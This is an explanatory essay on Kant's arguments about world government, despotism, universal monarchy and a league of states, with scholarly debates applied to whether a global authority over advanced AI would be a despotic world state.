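# Kant's objection to a world state and the danger of global control over AI

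## Right, republic and despotism: the terms of Kant's argument

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) argued that states have a duty to replace war between them with law, but that a single power over all of them would end in despotism. If advanced artificial intelligence is dangerous enough to need control by all of humanity, would the controller be the world state Kant feared, a single supreme authority able to coerce everyone on earth? The answer depends first on what Kant meant, because several of his terms have since changed meaning, including "republic", which for him could be a state with a king, and "universal monarchy", which did not require a monarch.

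Kant develops the argument in five texts. *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Purpose* (1784) is a short essay on where history is heading. Kleingeld (2006) points out in *Kant's Theory of Peace* that in this essay Kant wanted a federation with the power to coerce its member states. *Conjectural Beginning of Human History* (1786) reads the opening chapters of Genesis as a guess at how society began. *On the Common Saying* (1793), which scholars call *Theory and Practice*, attacks the idea that a principle can be right in theory and still useless in practice. *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) sets out Kant's proposals in the form of a treaty. Its six preliminary articles prepare for peace, for instance by forbidding secret reservations in peace settlements and the purchase of one state by another, and its three definitive articles establish it. The *Doctrine of Right*, the first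 part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), is the last and most systematic of the five, and an old English translation prints it as *The Science of Right*.

Scholars cite all of these by volume and page of the German collected works, which the Prussian Academy of Sciences began to publish in 1900. Most modern translations print the Academy numbers in the margin. For example, 8:352 means volume 8, page 352, where *Toward Perpetual Peace* defines republic and despotism. The four essays are in volume 8 and the *Doctrine of Right* is in volume 6. References such as §44 are to numbered paragraphs of the *Doctrine of Right*.

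### Right and the state of nature

Kant's word *Recht*, translated as "right", covers what English divides among law, justice and rights. It concerns only how one person's actions affect what other people are free to do. Motives, wishes and purposes are irrelevant. When a merchant buys goods, to use Kant's example, right concerns whether buyer and seller agreed freely, not whether the merchant profits. Kant therefore defines right as the set of conditions under which each person's freedom of action can coexist with everyone else's, under laws that hold for all.

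Freedom in this sense means independence from being compelled by another person's choice. It is the only right that people have by birth, and it brings a kind of equality, in that others may not bind a person to more than that person could bind them to in return. This right is separate from welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, Kant denied that a state may impose a conception of happiness on its citizens, even a sound one, because doing so treats them as children who cannot judge what is good for them.

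Kant holds that every right in the strict sense carries an authority to compel. A wrong is an obstacle to someone's freedom, and force that removes the obstacle restores that freedom, so the force is consistent with right. A creditor with a right to payment, for example, can make the debtor pay and need not rely on the debtor's conscience.

An authority to compel is dangerous where nobody has the standing to say when it applies, as in what Kant calls the state of nature, a condition without common public law. Suppose two farmers sincerely disagree about a strip of land. Each has as much right as the other to act on a private judgement, and no judge can bind them both, so the stronger one gets the strip. Geismann (1996), in *World Peace*, insists that this problem does not depend on people being wicked, and complains that the old translation of §44 loses the point. Kant wrote that each party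 in a state of nature has "its own right to do what seems right and good" to it, but the translation turns this into a remark about what people naturally do. If the case for common law rested on bad behaviour, better behaviour would weaken it. On Geismann's reading, even a society of saints would need legislators and judges, though not police.

Ownership raises the same problem. Someone who fences off a field claims that everyone else is obliged to keep out, but one person's decision alone cannot create an obligation for everybody. Kant therefore regards the holding as provisional until a public authority confirms it.

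In a footnote at 8:349, Kant argues that people who live beside others without any common law harm them even without attacking them, because the lawlessness of that condition is a constant threat. The others may demand that such neighbours either join them under a civil constitution or move away. The *Doctrine of Right* seems at first to contradict this. According to §42, people who intend to stay in a state of nature do one another no injustice even when they fight, since each allows the other the same liberty, yet they are in the wrong in the highest degree for wanting to stay there. The two passages are consistent if the wrong lies in the condition rather than in any particular attack. An attack breaks no shared law, because none exists yet, and people's duty to one another is to establish it.

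Kant also disagrees here with Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who made the state of nature famous. Hobbes argued that people should accept a sovereign because each will be better off. Kant thought the duty holds whether or not a person gains by it, and that others may force anyone reluctant to live under common law. He thought that states are also in a state of nature with one another, but what follows for them is a harder question.

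### Three levels of public right

Kant uses "public right" for the laws that an authority must publish to bring about a lawful condition. It has three levels. The right of a state governs the people within it, and international right governs relations between states. Cosmopolitan right, which Kant introduced as a separate category only in 1795, governs relations between states and foreigners, such as traders, travellers and would-be settlers. Because the earth's surface is finite, people cannot avoid each other indefinitely. Kant therefore warns in §43 that if law is missing from any one of these relationships, the legal structure of the others will collapse too.

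Kant's third definitive article limits cosmopolitan right to hospitality (8:357–358), meaning a stranger's right to arrive somewhere without meeting hostility. This is much narrower than the name might suggest, which sounds like the basis for a world government or a charter of human rights. The hosts may turn the stranger away if doing so does not cause the stranger's death. Kleingeld describes cosmopolitan right as a right to present oneself and make a request, not a right to enter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Kant goes further and holds that no state may deny foreigners a right to travel in its land, but this is hard to reconcile with the permission to turn people away.

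Kant used the limit against the European trading powers, for whom visiting a country was the same as conquering it, and he called China and Japan wise for restricting their access. In his theory, people's basic claims against any government have a different source, the innate right to freedom.

### Republic and despotism

Kant classifies states in two independent ways (8:352). The first is by the number of people who hold supreme power: a single ruler (autocracy), a group (aristocracy) or everyone (democracy). The second is by how they use that power, which makes the state either a republic or a despotism. In a republic the executive power, which carries out the laws, is separate from the legislative power, which makes them. In a despotism the same power makes the laws and carries them out, and the ruler treats the public will as a private will.

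Kant supports the distinction with a comparison from logic. A law is like the major premise of a syllogism, which makes a universal statement, and execution is like the minor premise, which brings a particular case under it. One premise cannot do both. In politics, a power that both writes the rule and decides whom to apply it to can fit the rule to the person, so the law no longer restrains it.

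A republic must also be representative, meaning that whoever legislates does so on behalf of the whole people. Kant's test in *Theory and Practice* is whether a whole people could possibly agree to the law (8:297). Hereditary privileges fail it because those outside the favoured class would have no reason to accept them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a monarch's state is republican in Kant's sense if the monarch issues laws in the name of the people's will and leaves their enforcement to ministers. Kant's own example is Frederick II of Prussia, though he writes merely that Frederick "at least said" he was only the highest servant of the state.

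Kant holds that democracy is necessarily a despotism, but by democracy he means direct democracy, in which the assembled people both pass laws and execute them. "All" then decide about one person, and if need be against that person, who is nevertheless one of the "all". Athenian ostracism is a good example, though Kant does not mention it here. The citizens could vote to exile one of their number for ten years without a charge or a trial. A modern democracy with elected representatives and a separate executive counts as a republic in Kant's scheme.

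It is less clear how much voting such a republic needs. Kleingeld describes it as a system in which citizens enact the laws through their representatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats elections as Kant's ideal, not a requirement. But it points to one passage where he does seem to require them, where he says that citizens must consent, through their representatives, to each declaration of war (6:345–346).

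Despotism in this sense does not require cruelty. Kant calls paternal government, which treats citizens as children, "the most despotic government of all" (§49). A run of good rulers also does not show that a constitution is sound. Titus and Marcus Aurelius governed Rome admirably, but their successors were Domitian and Commodus, who were plainly unfit from early on. Kant argues in a note (8:353) that a good constitution would have kept such men from ruling.

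### Four world orders

Readers of Kant often confuse four global political arrangements. Because Kant holds that right includes an authority to coerce, the clearest way to distinguish them is by who can coerce whom.

| Arrangement | What becomes of existing states | Who can coerce whom |
|---|---|---|
| Universal monarchy | One power absorbs all the others | The surviving power can coerce everyone; no other state remains to oppose it |
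| Unitary world state | They dissolve into a single state of individuals | The world government can coerce every individual directly |
| World republic, or state of states | They keep their internal constitutions under common laws | The common authority can coerce member states; each state can coerce its own citizens |
| League | They keep their independence and may leave | The league can coerce nobody; each state can coerce its own citizens |

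Universal monarchy is Kant's term for a world in which, as Kleingeld puts it, a single superpower has absorbed the other states. That superpower could have any constitution at home. The term is older than Kant's use of it. The poet Dante wanted a universal monarch in the early fourteenth century, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *World Government* (2006), his ruler would keep the kings within their borders and judge their disputes. Dante's kingdoms would therefore survive, unlike the states absorbed into Kant's universal monarchy.

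Separate states would disappear in a unitary world state, just as they would if one power absorbed all the others, so the two are easy to confuse. They differ in how the single state comes about and whose will it expresses. Anacharsis Cloots, a radical of the French Revolutionary period, wanted to abolish sovereign states by social contract and replace them with one republic in which all people would be fellow citizens. No existing power would absorb the rest. Kant objected on conceptual grounds to any such fusion. International right concerns how separate peoples should relate to each other, but many peoples inside one state "would make only one people" (8:354), so fusion would remove the parties whose relations international right is meant to regulate.

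A world republic keeps separate states but places them under common laws, roughly as a state does with its citizens, and can enforce those laws against a state that breaks them. Kant also calls this a state of peoples. He was vague about how it would work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the force might come from the other members acting jointly or from a separate body commanded by the world republic itself.

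A league has no such force. Kant pictured it as a congress where states bring their disputes for mediation and arbitration, and he contrasted it with the United States of America, whose constitution makes the union indissoluble (6:351). He called the league the "negative surrogate" for the world republic (8:357), a substitute that holds war back without putting states under enforceable law. Of the four, only the league is not a world state. This is easy to miss because Kant used one German word, *Bund*, for both a league and a federation that can coerce its members, and "federation" in an English translation may mean either.

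## What Kant said against universal monarchy

Kant warned against a world state in only a few sentences of his works from the 1790s, most of them asides in arguments about something else. He explained these warnings so briefly that scholars still disagree about whether he feared only conquest or any single authority over humanity, including one that states set up voluntarily.

### The warnings of 1793 to 1797

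In *Theory and Practice*, Kant argues that constant war should drive states, even against their will, into a common constitution for the whole world, just as violence eventually drove individuals to accept public law (8:310). But he allows that such a universal peace might be "still more dangerous to freedom from another quarter", because it might lead to "the most fearful despotism". In that case, war should push states into a federation without a single head instead, under a law of nations that they have agreed on together. Kant's only evidence for the danger is a remark in parentheses that this has happened more than once to states that grew too large, and he does not name them. He puts the warning in an "if" clause, so he is not claiming that a common constitution must end in despotism. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, takes the clause to mean that a world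 state need not be despotic but runs a greater risk of it than individual states do.

Two years later, in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant stated the objection without an "if" (8:367). He writes that independent neighbouring states are in a condition of war, but that even this is better than their fusion by one power that outgrows the others and becomes a universal monarchy. Laws lose their force as a government's borders expand, and a "soulless despotism" first destroys "the seed of good" and then falls into anarchy. In 1793 Kant had imagined states driven into a common constitution by the hardship of constant war, not absorbed by a stronger neighbour, and he had not described what would become of the despotism afterwards. He adds that every state, or its ruler, wants a lasting peace in which it rules the whole world, which makes universal monarchy itself a plan for peace and the one that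 comes most naturally to a strong state.

Kant, in *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (1793), treats the same ambition as a regular pattern in history. In a footnote about churches (6:123), he suggests that human beings have a propensity, perhaps given to them by design, that makes every state try to subjugate all the others and found a universal monarchy. Once the state reaches a certain size, it breaks up of its own accord into smaller ones. Each church likewise hopes to become the universal church, and splits into sects once it has spread far enough to rule. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (Kleingeld 2004) quotes Kant's warning in the same footnote against a "premature" fusion of states, which is harmful because it comes before people have become morally better. Earlier in the book (6:34), Kant is just as gloomy about the alternative, a league of peoples as a world republic. He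 writes that civilized states have made up their minds never to leave their state of nature, and that everyone ridicules the hope of perpetual peace through such a league.

By 1797 Kant thought size was a problem for the world republic too. In Kleingeld's paraphrase of the *Doctrine of Right* (6:350), a state of states that grew too large could no longer govern its territory or protect each member, while several such bodies side by side would bring war back. Kant's concern here is that the oversized federation would be too weak, and he does not suggest that it would oppress anybody. He concludes that perpetual peace is an "unrealizable idea", but that states can and should keep moving closer to it.

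Kant had partly changed his mind since 1784, when *Idea for a Universal History* proposed a coercive federation of states on the model of individuals forming a state. Kleingeld argues that he later saw a flaw in this model, because states already have internal laws and individuals in a state of nature do not. In 1795 he therefore proposed a voluntary league as the "negative surrogate" for a world republic, but kept the republic as the goal. In 1797 he still held that international right remains provisional until states unite much as individuals do when they form a state.

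Kant also thought before the 1790s that peace could come too early. In *Conjectural Beginning of Human History* (1786), he wrote that war was still an indispensable means of advancing culture, and that perpetual peace would do people good only once culture was complete, "God knows when" (8:121). In his lectures on anthropology, he expected a state of states to take thousands of years to achieve. In the 1790s he added the fear that a common authority might end in despotism.

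### The argument in steps

Kant packs the argument of 8:367 into very few lines. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The further a government's territory extends, the less force its laws have.
2. A ruler without limits, having absorbed the other states, rules as a despot and destroys "the seed of good".
3. The despotism then falls into anarchy.
4. Separate states in a league are therefore better than universal monarchy.

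Kant goes even further than this conclusion. He ranks separate states above universal monarchy even when no league stops them from fighting.

Kant's claims that laws weaken with distance and that despotisms collapse are empirical, so history could refute them. His claim about the despot is partly empirical, because it predicts how an unlimited ruler will behave, and partly a claim of right, because calling the rule despotic means judging that the ruler treats the public will as a private one. His conclusion is a claim of right. He holds that separate states are better "according to the idea of reason", not that people in them are richer or happier.

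The facts alone don't settle whether separate states are better than a universal monarchy, so Kant needs a further principle of right. Elsewhere in the essay he holds that any legal order, even one that is only partly just, is better than none (8:373, note). By itself this principle could favour the universal monarch, because a despot puts everyone under one government, while separate states have no common law. Kleingeld's point about law within states answers this. Separate states lack law only in their relations with one another, and a conqueror may abolish republican institutions that some of them already have. If the conqueror's empire then collapses, people are left without law in any of their relations.

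The collapse into anarchy matters more to Kant's argument than its place at the end of his sentence suggests. If universal monarchy ends in anarchy, it is worse than separate states by any measure, because people lose the law they had and get no lasting peace in return. Otherwise, Kant would have to weigh a stable despotism against recurring war, which is a harder comparison.

Kant does not explain what he means by "the seed of good". He probably means the moral predisposition he mentions at 8:355, which is dormant for now but may eventually let people overcome the evil in themselves. His evidence for this predisposition is that even states that go to war appeal to right to justify themselves, although no court can hold them to it. Fang connects the seed with the public spirit that makes citizens take an interest in their government. On either reading, the subjects of a universal monarchy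 lose more than their present freedom. Kant thought that an ordinary despotic state could become a republic by gradual reform. If universal monarchy destroys the seed of good, a despotic world state could not do the same, because its people would no longer have what reform requires.

Kant's claim that a universal monarchy's laws would barely reach its provinces seems to conflict with his claim that its rule would be crushing. A government strong enough to crush everybody ought to be able to enforce its laws.

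Weak laws and despotism can coexist if a ruler can have force without law. In *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), Kant sorts political conditions by whether they contain freedom, law and force (7:330). A republic has all three, despotism has law and force without freedom, and barbarism has only force. Anarchy in this scheme has law and freedom without force, which cannot be quite what Kant meant by the anarchy that follows a despotism. According to Fang, Kant had not yet separated barbarism from despotism in 1795, so the despotism of 8:367 includes rule without settled public laws. On this reading, the people who command soldiers can still rule by force after the laws have lost theirs.

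Suppose an empire's capital sets the tax at a tenth of the harvest. In a province three months' travel away, the governor takes a third, and the soldiers there obey the governor. The farmers suffer because the law is weak. Later, this governor and others stop sending revenue to the capital, and the empire breaks up into smaller states, as Kant describes in the *Religion*.

This reconciliation makes the argument consistent but narrows it. The farmers' oppressor is a local official whom the centre cannot control, whereas the warning in *Theory and Practice* concerns a commonwealth under a single head. A world government whose laws reached everywhere, perhaps with the help of better technology, would not become despotic in this way, so Kant would need another reason to expect despotism from it. He does not give one at 8:367, where he mentions the weakening of law and then soulless despotism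 without explaining how they are connected.

### The peace of the graveyard

The title of *Toward Perpetual Peace* comes from a joke on a Dutch innkeeper's sign, which put those words above a picture of a graveyard. Kant begins by wondering whom the joke was about (8:343), and he returns to the picture several times. A war of extermination, he writes, would bring perpetual peace only over "the great graveyard of humanity" (8:347). He calls the peace of a universal monarchy a "graveyard of freedom" (8:367), in which the subjects are alive but have lost the capacity to act for themselves.

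Kant contrasts two kinds of peace. A universal monarchy keeps the peace by weakening everyone's energies until nobody can resist. In the peace Kant prefers, peoples keep their energies and compete as vigorously as possible, but in balance with each other. Both stop war, but the difference is decisive for Kant because right protects people's freedom of action, and a universal monarchy ends violence by removing that freedom.

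Kant uses a similar mechanism within a state. He argues that even a nation of devils could form a good state if they were intelligent and arranged their constitution so that their hostile intentions held each other in check (8:366). None of them would have to become a better person. Between states, however, he wants more than a balance of hostile forces. He expects peoples to gradually come to agree on principles as well.

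Kant writes as though nature uses differences of language and religion to keep peoples from merging, while conceding that people add the idea of purpose in thought and cannot know it to be true (8:362). At first these differences breed hatred and supply pretexts for war. As culture grows and people approach agreement on principles, the same separate peoples can reach a peace by understanding each other. The differences thus hinder a would-be universal monarch long enough for independent peoples to develop and make peace. But trade, according to Kant, draws separated peoples together through self-interest (8:368).

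Kant holds in the *Religion* that there is one true religion, which is moral, and many kinds of faith. Two peoples can therefore keep separate scriptures and ceremonies and still accept the same moral principles.

The claim about language and religion is historically doubtful. The Ottoman Empire ruled speakers of many languages and followers of several faiths for centuries. Fang reports that critics such as Jürgen Habermas and Thomas Pogge attribute Kant's arguments of this kind to limited historical experience. More importantly, Fang adds that such differences could show at most that a world state is hard to establish, not that it is undesirable. Kant's objection to despotism therefore survives even if he was wrong about these differences.

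### What the objection is aimed at

Kant does not explain why one power over everyone would be despotic, so commentators have proposed explanations. Whether a world authority could avoid the objection depends on which explanation is correct.

Kleingeld reads Kant as objecting to a stronger state absorbing others, not as claiming that a federation of states is more likely to be despotic than its members. She credits Sharon Byrd with noticing in 1995 that many commentators mistake arguments against universal monarchy for arguments against every form of world government.

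The best evidence for this reading is what Kant says in favour of the world republic. At 8:357 he writes that the only rational way for states to leave their lawless condition is to accept binding public laws and form a state of peoples that eventually includes everyone. He would hardly have written this if he thought every such authority was a menace. Kleingeld also points out that Kant mentions the union of the American states without criticizing it. The second preliminary article also supports this reading. It compares a state to a tree trunk with its own roots and argues that grafting it onto another state treats a moral person as a thing (8:344), so annexation is wrong whatever kind of government follows it. Fang reports that Arthur Ripstein (2021) similarly reads the phrase "soulless despotism" as a rejection of colonialism.

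Fang replies that violent beginnings do not make a state despotic. Kant concedes that civil societies have usually begun with violence (6:339), and he defines despotism by how a state governs now. Fang argues that if Kant objected only to the method, he would not have rejected a world state in practice. Fang concludes that the danger exists in any world state, even a republic that states form voluntarily.

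The passage in *Theory and Practice* favours Fang. Kant warns there that universal peace may *lead to* despotism, which suggests that the danger develops after states have adopted a common constitution. They adopt it because they fear war, just as individuals formed the state because of violence, and the passage mentions no conqueror. A defender of Kleingeld could answer that Kant's examples are states that "have grown too large", which sounds like empires, and that in 1795 he described the danger specifically as one power outgrowing the rest. But this answer assumes that Kant narrowed his warning between 1793 and 1795, and he never said that he had.

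Fang's argument from the term "universal monarchy" is weaker. Fang cites Franz Bosbach's history of the concept, according to which the term meant, in the eighteenth century, a supreme power that could intervene coercively in the affairs of all European states. Fang infers that Kant meant a world state as such. But general usage cannot settle what Kant meant, because he describes universal monarchy himself, as a fusion of states brought about by one of them.

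The duty to keep approaching the world republic (6:350) is a bigger difficulty for Fang. If even a voluntary, republican world state is undesirable, it is hard to see why states should work towards one. Fang limits the claim to what Kant rejected in practice, which leaves room for the world republic as an idea of reason that people should respect without trying to build it. This fits Kant's preference for a league in 1795, but it fits the 1797 text less well, because the obstacle Kant names there is that such a large federation could not protect its members.

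B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka (2008), again as Fang reports them, argue that a single world state would be despotic because it would tend to eliminate cultural differences and would fail to allow for the many peoples inside it and their disputes. Their best support is the passage on language and religion, which comes right after Kant's warning. Fang objects that Kant does not use "people" in a cultural sense here and never thought a state's unity depended on a common culture. Kleingeld agrees that the word is not cultural here. A people in these texts is a group of individuals under common laws, and Kant has a separate term, *Stammvolk*, for a people with supposedly common ancestors. The structure of 8:367 also counts against Byrd and Hruschka, because Kant presents differences of language and religion as obstacles to universal monarchy and does not argue that erasing them would make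 it despotic.

Ingeborg Maus (2006) takes the limit on a state's size to be the largest territory in which democracy can work. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, whom Kant admired, had argued that democracy suits only small states, and Kant complains of excessive size at 8:310 and 8:367. But as Fang points out, Kant did not regard democracy as the opposite of despotism. He thought that direct democracy was always despotic and that a monarchy had a better chance of becoming a republic through gradual reform (8:353). In the *Doctrine of Right* he is harder on autocracy, which he calls the most dangerous form for a people because it leads so easily to despotism (6:339). That remark concerns the number of rulers, though, so it does not support Maus's claim about territory. Fang still finds Maus's reading more plausible than Byrd and Hruschka's and keeps part of it, arguing that citizens lose interest in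 a government that is too far from their lives.

### An authority that states create by consent

Suppose states sign a treaty creating a world authority that can enforce rules against them. If Kant was objecting to one state absorbing the others, as Kleingeld holds, his warning about universal monarchy does not apply to this authority, provided every member really agreed to join.

Thomas Carson argued in 1988 that a world government would not need everyone's agreement, because the great powers, or the nuclear powers, could unite and compel the other nations to join. Kleingeld answers that the citizens of those other nations would lose their political autonomy, and calls the process despotic. A world AI authority, meaning an international body with binding power over advanced AI everywhere, would have the same defect if the few states that lead in AI founded it and forced the rest to obey.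 Governments' signatures would not be enough either, because Kleingeld wants to protect the right of citizens to make their own laws. Any new powers for global institutions should therefore come only through fully democratic processes.

Even a free and democratic founding would not satisfy Fang. It shows that an authority began rightfully, but it does not restrain the people who run it fifty years later. Kant held that possessing power "unavoidably corrupts the free judgement of reason" (8:369), and a treaty does not exempt officials from this. But this applies to every government, so it does not by itself show that a world authority would be more dangerous than a state. Fang therefore needs a restraint that states have and a world authority would lack, and proposes two candidates, competition from outside and a public that pays attention.

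This argument is most convincing against a unitary world state. In a world republic, the members would keep their own legislatures and public debates, which might restrain the common authority. Fang doubts that local politics could restrain it, because in Kant's theory local governments have only the power that the sovereign grants them, and no constitution can authorize anyone to resist the sovereign (6:319). But a member state of a federation would be more than a local government if it kept some powers that the centre had not granted and could not take back.

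Whether it could keep them depends on whether sovereignty can be divided. Some critics of Kant, whom Kleingeld discusses, think it can, and that states could give up sovereignty in their relations with one another while keeping it at home. A world authority on those terms would have little in common with the empire of 8:367. Its main problem would be the one Kant raised in 1797, whether it could protect members spread over the whole earth. If sovereignty cannot be divided, states that consent to a common authority are consenting to a single head, and the warning in *Theory and Practice* applies to them even though nobody conquered them.

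## Does the duty to leave the state of nature require a world authority?

In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant seems to give two opposite answers to this question. At 8:357 he repeats that, according to reason, states can leave their lawless condition only by forming a state of peoples under binding public laws. But he adds that states do not want this at all, because of how they understand international right. He therefore settles for the "negative surrogate", a lasting and growing league that holds back war, although hostility may break out again at any time.

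If Kant proposed the league only as a concession to stubborn governments, then the duty to leave the state of nature calls for a world republic, and founding a world AI authority would fulfill part of that duty. If he preferred the league on principle, much weaker institutions might satisfy the duty for now.

### The domestic analogy

The argument for a world authority relies on what scholars call the domestic analogy, the claim that states are to one another as lawless individuals are. It has four premises and a conclusion:

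1. People who can affect one another and have no common law wrong each other just by staying in that condition.
2. They therefore have a duty to leave it, and each may force the others to leave it too.
3. The only way to leave it is to submit to a common authority that makes laws, judges disputes and enforces its judgements.
4. States can affect one another and have no common law.
5. States therefore have a duty to submit to a common authority, and each may force the others to do so.

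Kant accepts the fourth premise. Victory in war settles a dispute between states but does not determine who was right, and a peace treaty ends one war but leaves pretexts for the next (8:355). In 1793 he seemed to accept most of the conclusion too. Laschet, in *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant*, quotes his claim in *Theory and Practice* that nothing can counteract war except enforceable public laws to which every state submits, as individuals do.

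By 1795, however, Kant denied that states may force one another into a wider legal order. He writes that the rule that individuals ought to leave the lawless condition "cannot also apply to states under international right", because states already have a legal constitution internally and have "outgrown" coercion by others to bring them under a wider one (8:355–356). Yet on the same page he calls peace an immediate duty. He thus separates the duty to leave the state of nature from the permission to force others out of it.

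Kleingeld holds that Kant had accepted the whole analogy in 1784. Katz (2018) replies in *Kant's 'Bund'* that the ambiguous word *Bund* supports this reading only for those already convinced of it, and that Kant's 1784 essay treats the perfect constitution as an ideal people can promote "only from afar". Both agree that the league in Kant's later works has no power to coerce, so the argument about states' duties does not depend on who is right about 1784.

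### The charge that Kant bends principle to fact

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in 1995 that Kant's own principles require a federation with coercive powers, and wanted to turn the United Nations into one. Thomas Pogge called Kant's account "extremely unsettled" and thought Kant tried one argument after another to avoid the world state to which his theory committed him. Kleingeld reports both views and describes the complaint they share with many other readers, that Kant says reason demands a state of states but then drops the demand because governments dislike it. That would be embarrassing for Kant, because his *Theory and Practice* attacks this kind of excuse.

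Kleingeld replies that individuals in a state of nature, unlike states, have no legal order to lose. If the strongest of them force the rest into a state and rule it despotically, Kant still counts this as progress. When states use force in the same way, the strongest state or alliance sets the terms, and nothing ensures that it is the most just.

Suppose an alliance of large despotisms forces a small republic into a federation with a common censor. The republic's citizens immediately lose both their free press and a legislature that could protect it.

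This risk cannot be the whole reason. If it were, an alliance of just republics could rightly force a despotism to join, since its subjects would probably gain freedom. Kant rules this out in the fifth preliminary article, which forbids any state to interfere by force in another's constitution. A people's bad government may be a warning to its neighbours, but it does not injure them (8:346). According to Kleingeld, the alliance would violate the right of the state's people to make their own laws. They may want to be rid of their despot and still not want to join this federation on these terms, so deciding for them is paternalistic even if the decision is a good one.

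The weak point in Kleingeld's argument is that a despot's rejection of a treaty is no evidence of what the citizens would choose, since they have no say. The argument must therefore be that the coercing states have no standing to presume what the citizens want, not that they override a known wish. Caranti's *The Kantian Federation* shows that intervention does no wrong if a state has collapsed into mere force without law, because no legal order remains to respect. A functioning government that commits atrocities is still protected, so Kant's objection to compulsion covers any state that has some law, even a bad one.

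*International Right and Kant's World-Federation* instead takes the states' unwillingness to express a general will that is valid independently of experience, on the ground that nobody could reasonably will a world state that would end in despotism. This reading would clear Kant of the charge, but it fits the passage badly. Kant says there that states reject in practice what is right in theory, and the general will could hardly reject what is right in theory.

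In *The World Republic, The State of States or The League of Nations?*, Wyrębska-Đermanović (2019) distinguishes two levels of argument. The pure concept of right, which ignores history, leads to a single republic for all humanity. Taking existing states into account leads to a league instead, because each state has a legal order that others must respect. On this view, governments may not dissolve their own states, and only the people of the whole world, acting together as citizens, could found a world republic.

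The texts on the whole support Kleingeld, but Laschet has the best evidence on the other side, a passage in §53 of the *Doctrine of Right* that remains hard to explain. Kant writes there that states may "compel each other to abandon the state of war" and set up a lasting peace under a common constitution, which looks like the permission he withdrew two years earlier. But the next paragraph, which Katz quotes, says the arrangement that follows should be a league without sovereign authority, which members may renounce at any time (6:344–345). Compelling a state to join a league it may leave the next day makes little sense, and Laschet himself concludes that states must not force each other even into a league. In his drafts for *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant also says that states may resist being forced into a federation because they already have public law within them (23:168).

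Thomas Carson keeps the analogy between individuals and states intact by proposing that the great powers unite and compel everyone else. His view is more consistent than that of most of Kant's critics, who invoke the analogy but let states join and leave as they please. But Kleingeld notes that the members of Carson's world government need not be democracies, that the government has a far-reaching intelligence network and enough military force to defeat any national army while that army is still forming, and that Carson trusts rules alone to prevent a military takeover. Kant's distinction between individuals and states rules out this proposal, whatever safeguards Carson might add.

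### The charge that Kant thinks a state of states is impossible

Carson and others also accuse Kant of a mistake about sovereignty. At 8:354 he mentions a contradiction in connection with a state of peoples. They take him to mean that a state under a superior is no longer a state, which would make a state composed of states a contradiction in terms. They reply that sovereignty can be divided, so states could transfer decisions about war and keep the rest.

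Kleingeld partly blames this reading on H. B. Nisbet's widely used translation, in which Kant calls the idea of an international state contradictory. In the German, a world state contradicts the assumption behind international right that there are several states to regulate. Kleingeld also argues that if Kant had thought a state of states impossible, he would have had no reason to mention at 8:357 that states do not want one. Someone who had proved that square circles are impossible would not go on to explain that people are unwilling to draw them.

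This shows that Kant did not make the mistake, but also that the point about international right cannot justify the league. Ulas (2021), in *Institutionalising Kant's Political Philosophy*, observes that solving a legal problem can change the parties to it. Individuals stop being lawless individuals when they become citizens, and nobody thinks this makes domestic law contradictory. States might likewise become units of a world federation.

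Caranti offers a better reason for refusing to divide sovereignty. A state may be able to share some powers, but it is no longer sovereign if it gives up exclusive control over its use of force against outsiders, which is the power a peace federation would most need. Caranti agrees with Kleingeld that only a world republic or a coercive federation could guarantee peace, and that Kant kept hoping states would freely choose one. But Caranti doubts they could do so without violating the rights of citizens who object. If 60 percent of a country votes to merge it into a world republic, the other 40 percent lose their state as well.

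Katrin Flikschuh goes further. As Ulas presents her argument, a state is a moral agent whose will is sovereign, so others may not force it under a superior, and it ought not to submit to one voluntarily either. It must instead impose its international duties on itself. This fits Kant's league well but is much harder to reconcile with his statement that a state of peoples is the only rational way out of the lawless condition.

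### The charge that a league changes nothing

Friedrich Gentz, a Prussian political writer, made the most practical objection in 1800. He argued that states keep a voluntary treaty only while no signatory has both the will and the power to break it, and that in that case there would have been peace without the treaty. Habermas repeated the point about the League of Nations, whose aggressive members left in the 1930s. The philosopher Otfried Höffe, whom Laschet quotes, calls Kant's league "a legal solution without security" that can only be a transitional stage.

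Kant says little about how the league would work. His fullest account is in the *Doctrine of Right* (6:350–351), where he describes a permanent congress through which states could settle disputes "as if by a lawsuit" instead of by war. Any neighbouring state may join, and the members may dissolve it at any time. His precedent is the assembly of the States General at The Hague in the first half of the eighteenth century. The ministers of most European courts, and even of the smallest republics, brought complaints about attacks there and treated the assembly as a kind of arbitrator for all of Europe. He complains that international right later survived only in books.

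Kleingeld uses this sketch to reply to Gentz. Suppose two states quarrel over a dam. Without a congress, they have to find a mediator and agree on a procedure after the quarrel has begun, and each may suspect the other of stalling. A congress would already have a procedure in place. Kant admits that this will not stop a government determined to fight. But Gentz claims that the league makes no difference to anyone, and testing that claim would require counting the wars that mediation prevented or shortened, which are harder to see than its failures.

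Gentz also assumes that a state's will to break the peace is fixed before it joins. That is doubtful, because a government may be more willing to fight when it has no other way to press its claim. Kleingeld adds that even a temporary peace gives states room to reform. They can spend money on schools instead of armies, and citizens who gain a say in government become less willing to vote for war.

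Some readers think such a congress would end the state of nature, not merely make it safer. *International Right and Kant’s World-Federation* argues that the league would be a legislature and a court without an executive, and that publishing common law is enough to create a lawful condition. But Kant writes at 8:356 that members need not subject themselves "to public laws and coercion under such laws", which is hard to reconcile with the league being a legislature.

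Arthur Ripstein's version of the duty, as Ulas explains it, requires only a court. Within a state, public authority has to settle who owns what, apply the law to doubtful cases and assure people that others will comply. On his view, states do not acquire territory as people acquire property, so they need only an impartial judgement about who is attacking and who is defending. Capps and Rivers (2011) likewise hold, in *Kant's Concept of International Law*, that law can exist without a global state once the member states are republics.

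These readings credit the league with more than Kant did. In 1797 he still called all rights between states provisional until states form a universal union (6:350). Joining the league is therefore a step out of the state of nature, and the one that states owe each other now, but it does not fully satisfy their duty to leave.

### An argument from the rights of foreigners

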